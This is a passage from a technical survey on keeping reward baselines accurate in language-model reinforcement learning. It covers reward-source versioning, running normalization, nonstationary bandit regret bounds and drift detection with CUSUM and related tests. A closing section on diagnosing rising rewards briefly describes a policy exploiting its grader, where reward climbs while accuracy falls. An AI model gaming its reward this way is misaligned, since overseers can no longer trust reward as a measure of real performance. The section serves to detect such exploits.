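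new baseline = μ₂ + (σ₂/σ₁) × (old baseline − μ₁)

If the four responses above are the probe set, the baseline correctly moves from 0.5 to 0.8 after the offset, and from 0.5 to 1.0 after the doubling. With 400 probes and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the differences between old and new scores, the estimated offset would typically be off by 0.01.

Wolf and colleagues use a similar standardization to compare reward models on 2,000 held-out prompts, though not to correct rewards during training. They prove that two reward models become identical after standardization if they differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier.

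The conversion fails when the change is not of that form. In the checker example, an average correction of +0.22 would be wrong for prompts whose answers both checkers already read correctly. When A and D swap scores, the mean and standard deviation stay the same, but the correlation between old and new scores is −0.6. Checking the correlation would therefore reveal a change in ranking that the conversion formula does not account for.

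Old probes can also miss changes that affect only new kinds of response, and a reward model retrained on the current policy's responses may change most on those. Scoring a current batch with both versions avoids this problem and needs no extra generation, but the old version has to remain available.

Tagging each reward with the version of its source adds almost no overhead. The run can then compute baselines only from matching rewards, convert rewards from other versions, or wait until one version has scored a whole group. The tag has to cover every part of the source, including the rubric, the judge's prompt and the judge model. Shao and colleagues used a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1-mini as their judge, which makes an unannounced change less likely. When changes aren't recorded, the run has to detect them from the rewards.

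Tags help most when changes are rare. In Cooper, the reward model changes at every step, so no earlier reward has a matching tag. In DR Tulu, the rubric can change every time a question is used. Group baselines suit both systems better than a history of rewards that would need constant correction.

Another approach is to average the new reward model's scores with those of earlier models, which makes each change smaller. If the fourth of four models scores everything 0.3 higher than the other three, the average rises by only 0.075, but scoring each response takes four times as much computation. Wolf and colleagues tried such averages with small reward models and found little improvement over using the latest model alone.

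### Running reward normalization

Many reinforcement learning systems standardize rewards with a running mean, and sometimes a running standard deviation. These statistics are computed from past rewards, so they too can lag behind a change in the reward source. The best-known experiments are mostly outside language models, and they test changing policies or different reward scales rather than a reward source that changes during a run.

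*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a running average from every reward in tasks that never end, such as managing a queue of jobs. Algorithms for these tasks often predict the sum of all future rewards, with each reward discounted by a factor γ for every step of delay. Adding a constant c to every reward raises all these predictions by c/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, an offset of 0.3 becomes 30, and the learner has to learn this offset before it can easily detect the small differences between actions. Subtracting the average reward removes the offset as soon as the average is accurate.

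In the queueing task, Naik and colleagues added an offset of −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. Standard Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, behaved very differently depending on the offset, while the centred version learned about equally well with all five. Each offset stayed fixed for the whole run, so the experiment did not test recovery from a sudden change.

Naik and colleagues warn against applying reward centering directly to tasks with a clear end, which include most language-model training. If each response gets a single reward, centering is the same as using a shared historical baseline. But an agent may get a reward at every turn. Suppose two agents each earn a total reward of 1, one in five turns and the other in ten. Subtracting 0.1 per turn leaves them with 0.5 and 0, so training would favor the shorter attempt. Subtracting the baseline once from the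 total avoids this.

PopArt solves a related problem for critics. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for Atari games, where a single reward is at most 1 in Pong but can reach 1,600 in Ms. Pac-Man. PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the critic's targets and trains the critic to predict the standardized targets. The critic's output g is then converted back to the original scale as σg + μ. Whenever μ or σ changes, PopArt adjusts the critic's last layer so that every prediction on the original scale stays the same.

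Keeping predictions the same is useful when only the normalization has changed, but it doesn't correct for a new reward source. If a new reward model adds 0.3 to every score, the critic has to learn from data to raise its predictions by 0.3. If the offset is already known from a probe set, it would be faster to add 0.3 to μ once without changing the last layer, which raises every prediction immediately.

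PopArt updates its statistics before it standardizes a target, so no standardized target can be larger than √((1 − β)/β), where β is the update rate. The limit is 100 for β = 0.0001 and about 6 for β = 0.025. Updating the statistics first would prevent the extreme advantages that BV-Blend can produce after a long run of identical rewards. But in a policy gradient, the divisor would then depend on the response's own reward, which generally biases the update.

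*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) used β = 0.0003 for game-playing agents and updated the running mean once for each sampled stretch of play. After a sudden jump in the targets, the mean would need about 2,300 updates to close half the gap. That is fast enough for a system that collects millions of samples, but far too slow for a reward history kept for a single prompt.

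K-Score replaces the running statistics with a Kalman filter. In Xia and Li's experiments with PPO, it cut the episodes needed to reach a target score from 306 to 77 on the pole-balancing task and from 991 to 750 on the landing task. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from better tracking. When they varied the assumed drift variance Q on the pole task, the agent needed 75 episodes at Q = 0.0001, 69 at 0.01, 170 at 0.1 and 98 at 1. The lack of a steady trend suggests that chance differences between runs were large.

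K-Score would also handle a change of scale poorly. It divides by the square root of the filter's variance P, which in the basic version depends on the assumed noise and not on the rewards, so if a new reward model doubles every score, the normalized rewards double too. The adaptive version estimates the noise variance R from the data, so R would quadruple. But P grows only with the square root of R, so P would double, the divisor would grow by a factor of about 1.4, and the normalized rewards would still be about 1.4 times too large.

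An offset also slows the adaptive version, because its noise estimate includes the baseline's lag. In the four-response example, adding 0.3 to every score would more than quadruple the noise estimate and cut the update rate by more than half when the baseline most needs to move.

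## What do nonstationary bandit results say about how much to forget?

In bandit theory, the best memory length depends on the length of the run, the total change in expected reward, and whether that change is gradual or abrupt. For gradual change, it grows in proportion to (T/V)^(2/3), where T is the number of steps and V is the total change. The tracking calculation for baselines gives the same exponent. But bandit guarantees are about the reward a learner loses by choosing the wrong action, so they don't directly apply to a baseline, which doesn't choose actions.

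### Regret and two models of change

In a bandit problem, a learner chooses one of K actions, called arms, in each of T rounds. It sees only the reward of the arm it chose, so it has to balance playing the arm that looks best against trying the others. When expected rewards change over time, the usual measure of performance is regret against the best arm at each moment:

regret = sum over all rounds of (highest expected reward − expected reward of the chosen arm)

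If the best arm has a mean reward of 0.7 and the learner plays an arm with a mean reward of 0.5 for 100 rounds, those rounds add 20 to its regret.

No learner can keep regret low if rewards change arbitrarily, so theorists limit the change in one of two ways. The breakpoint model holds every expected reward constant except at a limited number of unknown times. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) limits the total change with a variation budget V. The largest change in any arm's expected reward at each step, summed over all steps, can be at most V. A single jump of 0.5 uses as much of the budget as a climb of 0.001 per step for 500 steps.

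### Discounted and sliding-window UCB

Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms add a bonus to each arm's average reward, and the bonus is larger for arms with fewer plays. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyse two versions that forget. For rewards between 0 and 1, sliding-window UCB works as follows:

1. Play each arm once.
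2. For each arm, count its plays N in the last τ rounds and average the rewards from those plays.
3. Add a bonus of √(ξ log τ / N), where ξ is a constant that controls the amount of exploration. In the first τ rounds, the number of rounds so far replaces τ.
4. Play the arm with the highest total, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose τ = 100 and ξ = 0.5. Arm A has 80 plays in the window with an average of 0.6, and arm B has 20 plays with an average of 0.4. Adding each arm's bonus to its average gives totals of 0.77 and 0.74, so the learner plays A. As it keeps playing A, B's old plays drop out of the window and B's bonus grows. When B is down to 17 plays, its total just passes A's and the learner tries it again.

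Discounted UCB gives a play from j rounds ago a weight of γʲ, with γ slightly below 1. It uses these weights to compute each arm's average reward and the play count in its exploration bonus. If the learner plays one arm in every round, that arm's discounted average is an exponential average with an update rate of α = 1 − γ.

In these algorithms, forgetting keeps the averages current and makes the learner return to arms it has neglected. A baseline needs forgetting only to stay current.

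### The price of assuming that nothing changes

Garivier and Moulines bound the number of rounds, out of T, that sliding-window UCB with window length τ spends on a wrong arm. Apart from constants, the bound is (T log τ)/τ plus τ times the number of breakpoints. The first term comes from repeatedly exploring arms whose rewards have left the window, and the second from outdated rewards after each breakpoint. With a fixed number of breakpoints, the best window length and the resulting regret both grow as √(T log T). The best discount gives regret of order √T · log T. No policy can guarantee regret below order √T.

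These results require the learner to know T and the number of breakpoints in advance. They also assume that the gap between the best arm and the others doesn't shrink as T grows.

A policy designed for constant rewards does much worse when rewards change. If it rarely plays bad arms, it will be slow to detect when one of them becomes good. Garivier and Moulines prove that if a policy has regret R when nothing changes, there is a problem with two breakpoints on which its regret is at least proportional to T/R. Standard UCB averages over all past rewards, and its regret grows only as log T when nothing changes, so on some such problem its regret is at least of order T/log T, nearly the worst possible.

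In one of their simulations, an arm's success rate jumped from 0.4 to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 at round 5,000. Standard UCB responded to the rise quickly because it had rarely played that arm, so the arm's exploration bonus was large. After the fall, UCB took a very long time to return to the best remaining arm, which had a success rate of 0.5. The fallen arm's average still included up to 2,000 rewards from the good period, so the average behaved like a cumulative-mean baseline after a jump.

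Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, show that a single breakpoint can make regret grow in proportion to T. One example uses ε-greedy, which usually plays the arm with the best average reward and sometimes picks an arm at random. One arm always pays 0.5, while another pays 0 before the breakpoint and 1 after it. The second arm's average reaches 0.5 only when it has as many rewards from after the breakpoint as from before it, which matches the cumulative-mean lag formula. For any rate of random choices, ε-greedy has regret of at least T/8 on some problem with at most one breakpoint.

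Mendelson and Tadmor show that for every fixed window length, there is a problem with at most one breakpoint on which sliding-window UCB has regret of at least order T^(2/3). EXP3.S guarantees regret of about √T on the same class of problems. This doesn't contradict Garivier and Moulines, because they hold the gap between arms fixed as T grows, while Mendelson and Tadmor choose the gap that is hardest for the given window.

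### The rate for a variation budget

With a variation budget, Besbes and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee regret below order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), for V between 1/K and T/K. Their argument, with a fixed number of arms and ignoring constants, goes like this:

1. Divide the run into blocks of Δ rounds. In each block, make one random arm better than the others by 1/√Δ, which is too small for any learner to identify reliably within the block.
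2. The learner then loses about 1/√Δ per round, or T/√Δ over the whole run.
3. Changing the good arm uses about 1/√Δ of the budget per block. There are T/Δ blocks, so the total is T/Δ^(3/2), which must not exceed V.
4. The shortest block that the budget allows is therefore (T/V)^(2/3) rounds, and the loss is V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

They also give a policy that matches this rate up to a factor that depends only on the number of arms. The policy runs the Exp3 algorithm and restarts it from scratch about every (T/V)^(2/3) rounds.

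A sliding window gives the same answer by a more direct route. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, study linear bandits, in which each arm is a vector and its expected reward is a linear function of that vector. For a fixed number of dimensions, they bound the regret of a window of w rounds by order

wV + T/√w

The first term is the damage from outdated rewards, and the second is the damage from noise. A window of order (T/V)^(2/3) balances them.

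Two later papers found errors in the lemma behind the first term. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2021) concludes that the published guarantee therefore lacks a valid proof, and *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proposes a fix. The errors don't affect baselines. The lemma is about estimating a vector, and the corresponding statement for a plain average of rewards is obvious, because past expected rewards can't differ from the current one by more than the total change since then.

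For ordinary bandits, Wei and Srivastava prove that a window of K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3) achieves the best possible order of regret. Discounting with 1 − γ set to the reciprocal of that window achieves the same order, apart from an extra factor of log T. They attribute the extra factor to old rewards, which discounting never removes completely. But discounting stores only two numbers per arm, while a window has to store every reward inside it.

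These rates describe worst-case growth, so they are only a rough guide to a particular run. In simulations with two arms and V = 3, Besbes and colleagues found that regret grew as about T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When they let V grow in proportion to √T, the measured exponent was 0.92, compared with a predicted 0.83.

### From regret to baseline error

A baseline tracks one changing number, so K drops out. If expected reward climbs steadily, the change per step is v = V/T. Substituting this into the earlier formula for the best window, k ≈ (2s²/v²)^(1/3), gives

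k ≈ (2s²)^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3)

The baseline's summed absolute error also grows like regret. When expected reward only rises, each change increases the total lag by its size times the average age of the rewards, whether it happens at once or gradually, so the total lag is V times the average age. Noise adds about s/√k per step, so the summed error has the same form as wV + T/√w, which is of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3) with the best window.

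However, baseline error adds variance to the updates in proportion to the square of the error. When the reward climbs steadily, the typical error per step is of order (V/T)^(1/3), so the squared errors over T steps add up to order T × (V/T)^(2/3), or V^(2/3) T^(1/3).

The table shows this for a run of 1,000 steps in which the success rate rises by 0.5. The last column includes the constants, assuming that the success rate rises steadily, each step gives one right-or-wrong reward, and the window is full.

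| | Order of growth | Ignoring constants | With s² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best window | (T/V)^(2/3) | 159 | 126 |
| Summed absolute error | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 79 | 44 |
| Summed squared error | V^(2/3) T^(1/3) | 6.3 | 3.0 |

In a bandit, a regret of 79 would mean losing 79 rewards out of a possible 1,000. The baseline's squared error sums to 3.0, an average of 0.003 per step. At a success rate of 50%, this error makes the updates only about 1% noisier, if reward and gradient length are uncorrelated.

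The exponents are useful for adjusting the window when the length of a run changes. If a run takes eight times as many steps to achieve the same total improvement, the best window becomes four times as long and the average squared error falls to a quarter of its previous value.

Squared error also depends on how the variation budget is spread over the run. Suppose the whole rise of 0.5 happens in one jump. With an exponential average, the squared lag adds up to about V²/(2α), and the noise adds about Tαs²/2. The sum is smallest at α = V/(s√T), where it equals sV√T. In the example, α is then 0.032 and the summed squared error is 7.9, compared with 3.0 for the steady climb. The best average age of the rewards is about 32 steps instead of 63, and it grows as √T instead of T^(2/3), much like the best window in the breakpoint model.

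Baby and Wang (2019), in *Online Forecasting of Total-Variation-bounded Sequences*, prove this more generally. They study forecasting a drifting average from noisy observations, with no actions to choose, so their problem is the closest match to a baseline. Moving averages achieve the best possible rate when the change is evenly spread. If the total change, at most V, can be distributed over time in any way, no method that applies fixed weights to past observations can guarantee a summed squared error below order sV√T. The best achievable order is s^(4/3) V^(2/3) T^(1/3), plus V² and some smaller terms. Their lower bound assumes that V is more than about six times the noise s, or about 3.1 for right-or-wrong rewards, so it doesn't strictly cover the example.

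### Choosing a memory when the budget is unknown

Nobody knows V before a run starts. If the learner sets its window as if V were 1, Cheung and colleagues' regret bound grows in proportion to V + 1 instead of V^(1/3), which makes the bound useless when V is large. They therefore propose bandit-over-bandit, in which a second bandit picks a window length for each block of the run and learns from the reward which lengths work well. The regret bound is then of order V^(1/4) T^(3/4), again subject to the disputed lemma. For V = 0.5 and T = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is about 150, compared with 79 when the learner knows V.

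Bandit-over-bandit is slow partly because the algorithm gets results only for the window it is using. A baseline avoids this problem because the training program can compute it over many windows from the same rewards and compare how well each version predicts the next reward.

Baby and Wang's method, ARROWS, needs no budget. It predicts the average of all observations since its last restart. After each observation, it estimates how much the underlying average must have moved since then, ignoring fluctuations small enough to be noise, and restarts if the movement is too large. It therefore averages over more observations when rewards are stable than when they change. ARROWS achieves the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, but its guarantee requires a high noise threshold. With right-or-wrong rewards and 1,000 steps, a jump of 0.5 in the underlying average would trigger a restart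 only if it lay in the middle of more than 600 rewards.

A shared baseline may not need such methods. A success rate that only rises can't change by more than 1 in total, so V = 1 is a safe assumption. In the example, assuming V = 1 shortens the window from 126 to 79 and raises the typical error by only 9%, from 0.055 to 0.060.

The variation budget V can be larger for a single prompt than for the average over prompts, because it includes falls as well as rises. In Shen and colleagues' maths run, the average success rate on held-out problems rose by 7.6 points, but gains and later losses together came to at least 26.8 points per problem on average. Estimating V from the average curve would therefore lead to too long a memory for per-prompt baselines.

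### Where the comparison breaks down

A bandit's estimates determine which rewards it receives next, so if it underestimates an arm, it may stop playing that arm and never correct the mistake. A baseline receives the next reward however wrong it is, so it needs no exploration bonus. Underestimating every arm by 0.3 doesn't change which arm a bandit picks, but a baseline that is 0.3 too low makes every update noisier.

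Regret also doesn't measure how good a trained policy is. In on-policy training, baseline error cancels out of the average update, so a summed error of 79 doesn't mean 79 lost answers. A bandit lower bound doesn't limit the accuracy a model can reach with a poor baseline.

A more basic difference is that the standard bandit models, such as that of Cheung and colleagues, assume that the changes don't depend on the learner's choices. In language-model training, the updates cause much of the drift. A run in which the model learns nothing has a budget of 0 and needs no forgetting, while a successful run has a large budget. The baseline can also affect the budget, because it influences the updates that change the rewards.

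Some bandit models include change caused by the learner. Besbes and colleagues trace them to 1974 work by Gittins and Jones, in which an arm can change only when the learner plays it. Such arms are now called rested, while restless arms can change at any time. In a rising bandit, an arm's expected reward never falls and can increase as the learner plays it.

Regret against the best arm at each moment is misleading when an arm's reward improves with practice. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0.2 the first time and 0.01 more with each play, up to 0.9. A learner that plays the first arm for 1,000 rounds always chooses the arm that is currently best, so it has zero regret and collects a total reward of 500. Playing the second arm throughout would collect about 875. The benchmark has to compare whole sequences of choices, because each choice affects later rewards.

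Prompts resemble rested arms in that training on a prompt can raise the model's success rate on it. But they are also at least partly restless, because training on one prompt changes the model's answers to others. In Shen and colleagues' run, success rates on held-out problems rose and fell without any training on those problems. A baseline can therefore go stale between visits to a prompt, whereas the success rate on a fully rested prompt would stay the same until the next visit.

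### Choosing prompts by their stored success rates

Bandit methods apply more directly to the choice of training prompts. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, treat each prompt as an arm. Their method, MoPPS, aims for prompts that the model solves about half the time, because these give the most useful updates, so it doesn't try to maximize reward as an ordinary bandit would. It works as follows:

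1. Each prompt has a Beta distribution over its success rate, as in SPO. By default, both counts start at 1.
2. At each step, MoPPS picks a random set of candidate prompts and draws a success rate for each from its distribution. This is Thompson sampling, which gives uncertain prompts a chance of selection.
3. The model trains on the prompts whose draws are closest to 0.5.
4. MoPPS discounts the old counts of those prompts, moving them back toward their starting values, and adds the new successes and failures.

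Qu and colleagues compared MoPPS with random selection and with DAPO's filter for degenerate groups. The scores are average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, in percent.

| | 1.5-billion-parameter model | Responses generated | 7-billion-parameter model | Responses generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 48.6 | 737,000 | 59.3 | 287,000 |
| DAPO's filter | 52.0 | 2,933,000 | 62.4 | 1,147,000 |
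| MoPPS | 51.8 | 737,000 | 62.2 | 287,000 |

MoPPS nearly matched the filter with a quarter of the responses. Its stored success rates were accurate enough to rank prompts by difficulty, with a rank correlation above 0.5 between predicted and measured success. The rates also had to be updated during training. When Qu and colleagues estimated them only once, before training, the model did reasonably well early on, but its accuracy later declined.

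Their theoretical guarantee under drift is much weaker than these results. It bounds each step's error in terms of the previous step's error, and applying it repeatedly gives a limit above 0.5 for any discount. Guessing 0.5 for every prompt is never off by more than 0.5, so the bound guarantees nothing useful in the long run.

MoPPS also differs from discounted UCB in discounting a prompt's record only when it selects that prompt. Discounted UCB discounts every arm in every round, so an unselected arm becomes more uncertain and is eventually tried again. Suppose that under MoPPS a new prompt's first eight responses all fail, which leaves counts of 1 and 9. A success rate drawn from the resulting distribution falls between 0.4 and 0.6 only about 1% of the time. If training on other prompts then teaches the model to solve this one, the record stays the same and the prompt remains unlikely to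 be selected.

Discounting every prompt's record at each step, even when the prompt wasn't selected, would gradually restore the uncertainty. The constant 0.05 in Xu and Ding's sampling weights addresses the same problem more simply by keeping every prompt's chance of selection above zero.

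## Can drift detection show that a baseline is out of date?

Drift detection can show that a baseline is out of date, but only if the baseline adapts more slowly than the test detects changes. A fast-moving baseline absorbs a change in reward before the test has enough evidence to detect it, so it is safer to test rewards against a fixed reference. Even then, an alarm shows only that the average reward has changed, which could be due to learning, easier prompts, a changed grader or an exploit.

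### An average that should be zero

If a baseline is current, rewards minus the baseline average about zero over many responses. Misfit between a shared baseline and individual prompts mostly cancels out, because the baseline is too low for some prompts and too high for others. A lasting nonzero average therefore means that the baseline is out of date, either too low if the average is positive or too high if it is negative.

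The test has to use advantages from before any centring, because GRPO's group mean and SPO's batch normalization both force this average to zero.

Averaging can also hide errors when a model learns some prompts while it forgets others, as in Shen and colleagues' runs. If stored baselines are 0.2 too low on half the batch and 0.2 too high on the rest, the average error is zero although every baseline is wrong. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found a similar problem in monitoring the quality of a language model's outputs. A single test pooled over all topics never detected a mild decline in one topic, but separate tests for each topic did.

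### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a test that E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up small deviations until together they are convincing. To watch for a rise in reward:

1. Choose a reference value μ, and estimate σ, the standard error of a batch's mean reward.
2. After each batch, compute z = (mean reward − μ)/σ.
3. Update the sum: G = max(0, previous G + z − k), where k is a constant called the allowance.
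4. Raise an alarm when G reaches a threshold h.

A second sum, with −z in place of z, detects a fall. The allowance pulls the sum back toward zero when nothing has changed. The floor at zero prevents a long period without change from building up a deficit that would delay detection of a later change. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) gives half the shift to be detected as the best allowance. With this allowance, no other chart with the same false-alarm rate detects that shift sooner on average.

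Suppose each batch has 64 right-or-wrong rewards with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error of the batch's mean reward is σ = 0.5/8 = 0.0625. The success rate then jumps by 0.1, or 1.6 standard errors. With an allowance of 0.8 and a threshold of 5, the sum gains 0.8 per batch on average. It should reach 4.8 after six batches and 5.6 after seven, so the alarm should come at about the seventh batch. A standard approximation that accounts for noise gives about the same average delay. If the success rate doesn't change, the approximation gives one false alarm in roughly 15,000 batches.

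Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real drift. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model can stop reasoning, states that when CUSUM sums log-likelihood ratios, a threshold of log γ ensures an average of at least γ steps before a false alarm. In the example, the log-likelihood ratio is 1.6 times the amount that CUSUM adds, so a threshold of 5 corresponds to 8 and guarantees an average of at least e⁸, or about 2,980, batches before a false alarm. Making false alarms ten times rarer would delay detection by less than two batches.

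Small changes take much longer to detect. For a jump of 0.05, the expected delay is about 25 batches when the allowance is halved to match and the guarantee stays the same.

These figures assume independent rewards. If the 64 responses come from eight prompts with eight responses each, and success rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, the batch mean has a standard error of 0.117. A test that still used 0.0625 would give a false alarm about once every 60 batches.

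### How a moving baseline absorbs a jump

Now suppose the test uses the run's own exponential average as its reference, with an update rate of 0.1, which is close to the best rate for tracking a climb of 0.001 per step with batches of this size. Each batch closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the expected z shrinks from 1.6 to 1.44, then to 1.30. The sum grows only while z is above the allowance of 0.8.

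| Batches since the jump | Expected z, frozen reference | Expected sum, frozen reference | Expected z, moving average | Expected sum, moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 1.30 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 4.00 | 1.05 | 2.55 |
| 7 | 1.60 | 5.60 | 0.85 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 8.00 | 0.62 | 2.42 |

The expected sum peaks near 2.75 and then falls, so the test usually gives no alarm, although noise would push the sum past the threshold of 5 in a minority of runs. A slower baseline is easier to detect. With an update rate of 0.025, the expected sum passes 5 after eight batches. In this example, the expected sum reaches 5 only for update rates below about 0.05.

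The lack of an alarm is partly correct, because the baseline does catch up, with less than a tenth of the gap remaining after 22 batches. But the training team still doesn't know that rewards jumped, and if a faulty grader caused the jump, the fault is still there. To detect whether rewards have changed, rather than whether the baseline is currently wrong, the test needs a fixed reference.

The test may never detect a steady climb in rewards. If rewards rise by 0.001 per batch and the update rate is 0.025, the baseline settles 0.04 too low. That is 0.64 standard errors, which is less than the allowance, so the expected increments stay negative however long the climb lasts. If the test compares rewards with a frozen reference instead, the expected sum reaches 5 after about 75 batches, when the success rate has risen by 0.075. However, healthy training then keeps setting off alarms, and the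 run needs a new reference after each one.

A frozen reference also has to be accurate. The mean of ten batches is typically off by about 0.32 standard errors. If it is too low by that much, the expected time between false alarms drops from about 15,000 batches to about 800. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) similarly reports too many false alarms after a short calibration period in a test for radio networks.

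The Page-Hinkley test is closely related to CUSUM. The version in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Liu, Lee and Shroff, 2017) uses the mean of all observations so far as its reference. With 100 batches before the jump, this mean barely moves, and the expected alarm still comes at the seventh batch. With only ten, the expected sum peaks at 2.70, almost the same as for the exponential average.

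In Liu and colleagues' bandit experiments, which test performed better depended on the data. In simulations with randomly timed jumps, regret grew as about T^0.69 with Page-Hinkley and T^0.72 with a fixed-reference CUSUM. On Yahoo click data, where changes were more frequent, the exponents were 0.79 for Page-Hinkley and 0.69 for CUSUM. Liu and colleagues suggest that Page-Hinkley's running mean drifted away before the test could detect the change.

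### Tests that find their own reference

CUSUM needs a reference value and a target size for the change. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs neither. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, let a window of recent observations grow until its older and newer parts disagree. For rewards between 0 and 1, ADWIN tries different ways to split the n rewards in the window into n₀ older and n₁ newer ones. If the two averages differ by more than

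√[½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ)]

it drops the older part. If the expected reward hasn't changed within the window, each check shrinks the window with probability at most δ. If the expected rewards of the two parts differ by more than twice this cutoff, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − δ. The average of the remaining rewards can then serve directly as a baseline.

A generalized likelihood-ratio (GLR) test compares two explanations of the same rewards: one constant success rate, or one rate up to some step s and another after it. For right-or-wrong rewards, the test statistic is

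max over s of [s · kl(m₁, m) + (n − s) · kl(m₂, m)]

Here m₁ is the average reward up to s, m₂ is the average after it, m is the overall average, and kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) proves that with a suitable threshold, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. The proof covers any independent rewards between 0 and 1. Because the proven threshold is conservative, the paper recommends ln(n^1.5/δ) in practice.

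In the running example, suppose 100 stable batches precede the jump of 0.1. With δ = 0.01, the expected evidence reaches the threshold after about 13 batches for ADWIN and 16 for the GLR test, compared with seven for CUSUM. These delays aren't directly comparable, because the tests control false alarms in different ways. CUSUM also used the correct reference and the exact size of the jump, which wouldn't be known in a real run. In the bandit setting of *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Piecewise-Stationary Cascading Bandits* (2019), the GLR test detected changes faster on average than CUSUM.

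The GLR test is also slower to compute, because it checks every earlier step as a possible change point. Besson and colleagues show that checking only some of those steps keeps the same control of false alarms but can delay detection slightly.

### Restarting after an alarm

Discounting and sliding windows phase out old rewards at a fixed rate. Some bandit algorithms instead keep all their rewards until a test signals a change, then start again. The three below combine such a test with a UCB rule for choosing arms. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2018) introduced M-UCB.

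| | Test | An alarm resets | Knowledge needed for the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM-UCB | CUSUM against the mean of an arm's first M rewards | That arm | Run length, number of changes, smallest change |
| M-UCB | Compares the two halves of an arm's last w rewards | All arms | Run length, number of changes, smallest change |
| GLR-klUCB | GLR test | One arm or all arms | Run length |

All three also play every arm regularly, including arms that look bad, because a test can't detect a change in an arm without new rewards from it. Their regret bounds grow roughly as √T, but hold only when changes are large and far apart. Besson and colleagues also found mistakes in the proof of the CUSUM-UCB bound. The proof treats a random number of observations as fixed, so the bound is in doubt.

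M-UCB's assumptions are hard to meet. For a single stream of 64,000 rewards, or 1,000 batches, its formula requires a window of about 27,000 rewards to detect a jump of 0.1 and about 1,080 to detect a jump of 0.5. The algorithm can still work well when the assumptions are not met. In experiments that included the Yahoo data, its regret was at most half that of the best competing method.

For a baseline, resetting one arm corresponds to deleting one prompt's history. Detecting when to do this is slow if each visit gives one reward. If the success rate on a prompt jumps from 50% to 100%, a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5 takes ten visits to raise an alarm. By then, SPO's baseline has closed between a third and three quarters of the gap between the old and new rates. False alarms are less of a concern. If nothing changes, the upward test raises one about every 1,400 visits,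 which would wrongly reset about 12 histories in a pass through 17,400 prompts.

A change that affects every prompt, such as a new grader, is much easier to detect from the pooled rewards. The run can then reset or correct all the histories together.

The bandit algorithms discard even the rewards that triggered the alarm, but a training run can keep the rewards collected since the CUSUM was last at zero, because that time is an estimate of when the change began. In the example, that is about 448 rewards, enough for a new baseline with typical noise of 0.024. After a rise, the new baseline will tend to be slightly too high, because the alarm comes sooner when rewards happen to be high.

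### Finding the cause

An alarm about rising rewards might be good news. It might also come from a run like one that Verma describes, in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Telling these apart requires a saved set of prompts and the old policy's responses to them. Three comparisons then separate the main causes:

- **Rescore the old responses.** The responses haven't changed, so if their scores have, the reward source is different.
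- **Run the new policy on the old prompts.** If the current reward source scores its answers higher than the old responses, the policy has changed in a way that earns more reward. A different prompt mix can't explain the gap.
- **Measure quality independently.** An answer key, human ratings or tests that played no part in training can show whether the new answers are better.

| Reason for higher rewards | Old responses, rescored | New policy's answers to old prompts, compared with the rescored responses | Independent quality of those answers |
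|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Same | Higher | Higher |
| Easier prompts | Same | Same | Same |
| More lenient grader | Higher | Same | Same |
| Exploit | Same | Higher | Same or lower |

Several of these can occur in the same run. A grader that becomes more lenient only toward a new style of answer would also look like an exploit in this table, unless the old grader scores the new answers too.

The comparisons also have sampling error. With 400 saved prompts and one right-or-wrong answer per prompt from each policy, the difference in success rates has a standard error of at most about 0.035, so an improvement of 0.1 would stand out from the noise but one of 0.03 wouldn't.

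*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests tracking how far the gap between reward and true performance has moved from its value at the start of training. This separates a grader that was always too generous from one that the policy has learned to exploit. The gap is meaningful only if both measures use the same scale. A change in the grader's offset would also change the gap.

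*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares the average reward from a maker-calibrated judge with the policy's true accuracy over 100 training steps, using an answer key to label 25,600 of the policy's answers. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so the judge was slightly too strict, but its error hardly drifted.

The same reasoning applies to falling rewards. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a failed run in which a coding agent's training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 in 29 steps. Reward on held-out tasks also fell, from 0.230 to 0.014, which ruled out a fault in the training metric as the only cause.

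### Error rates in practice

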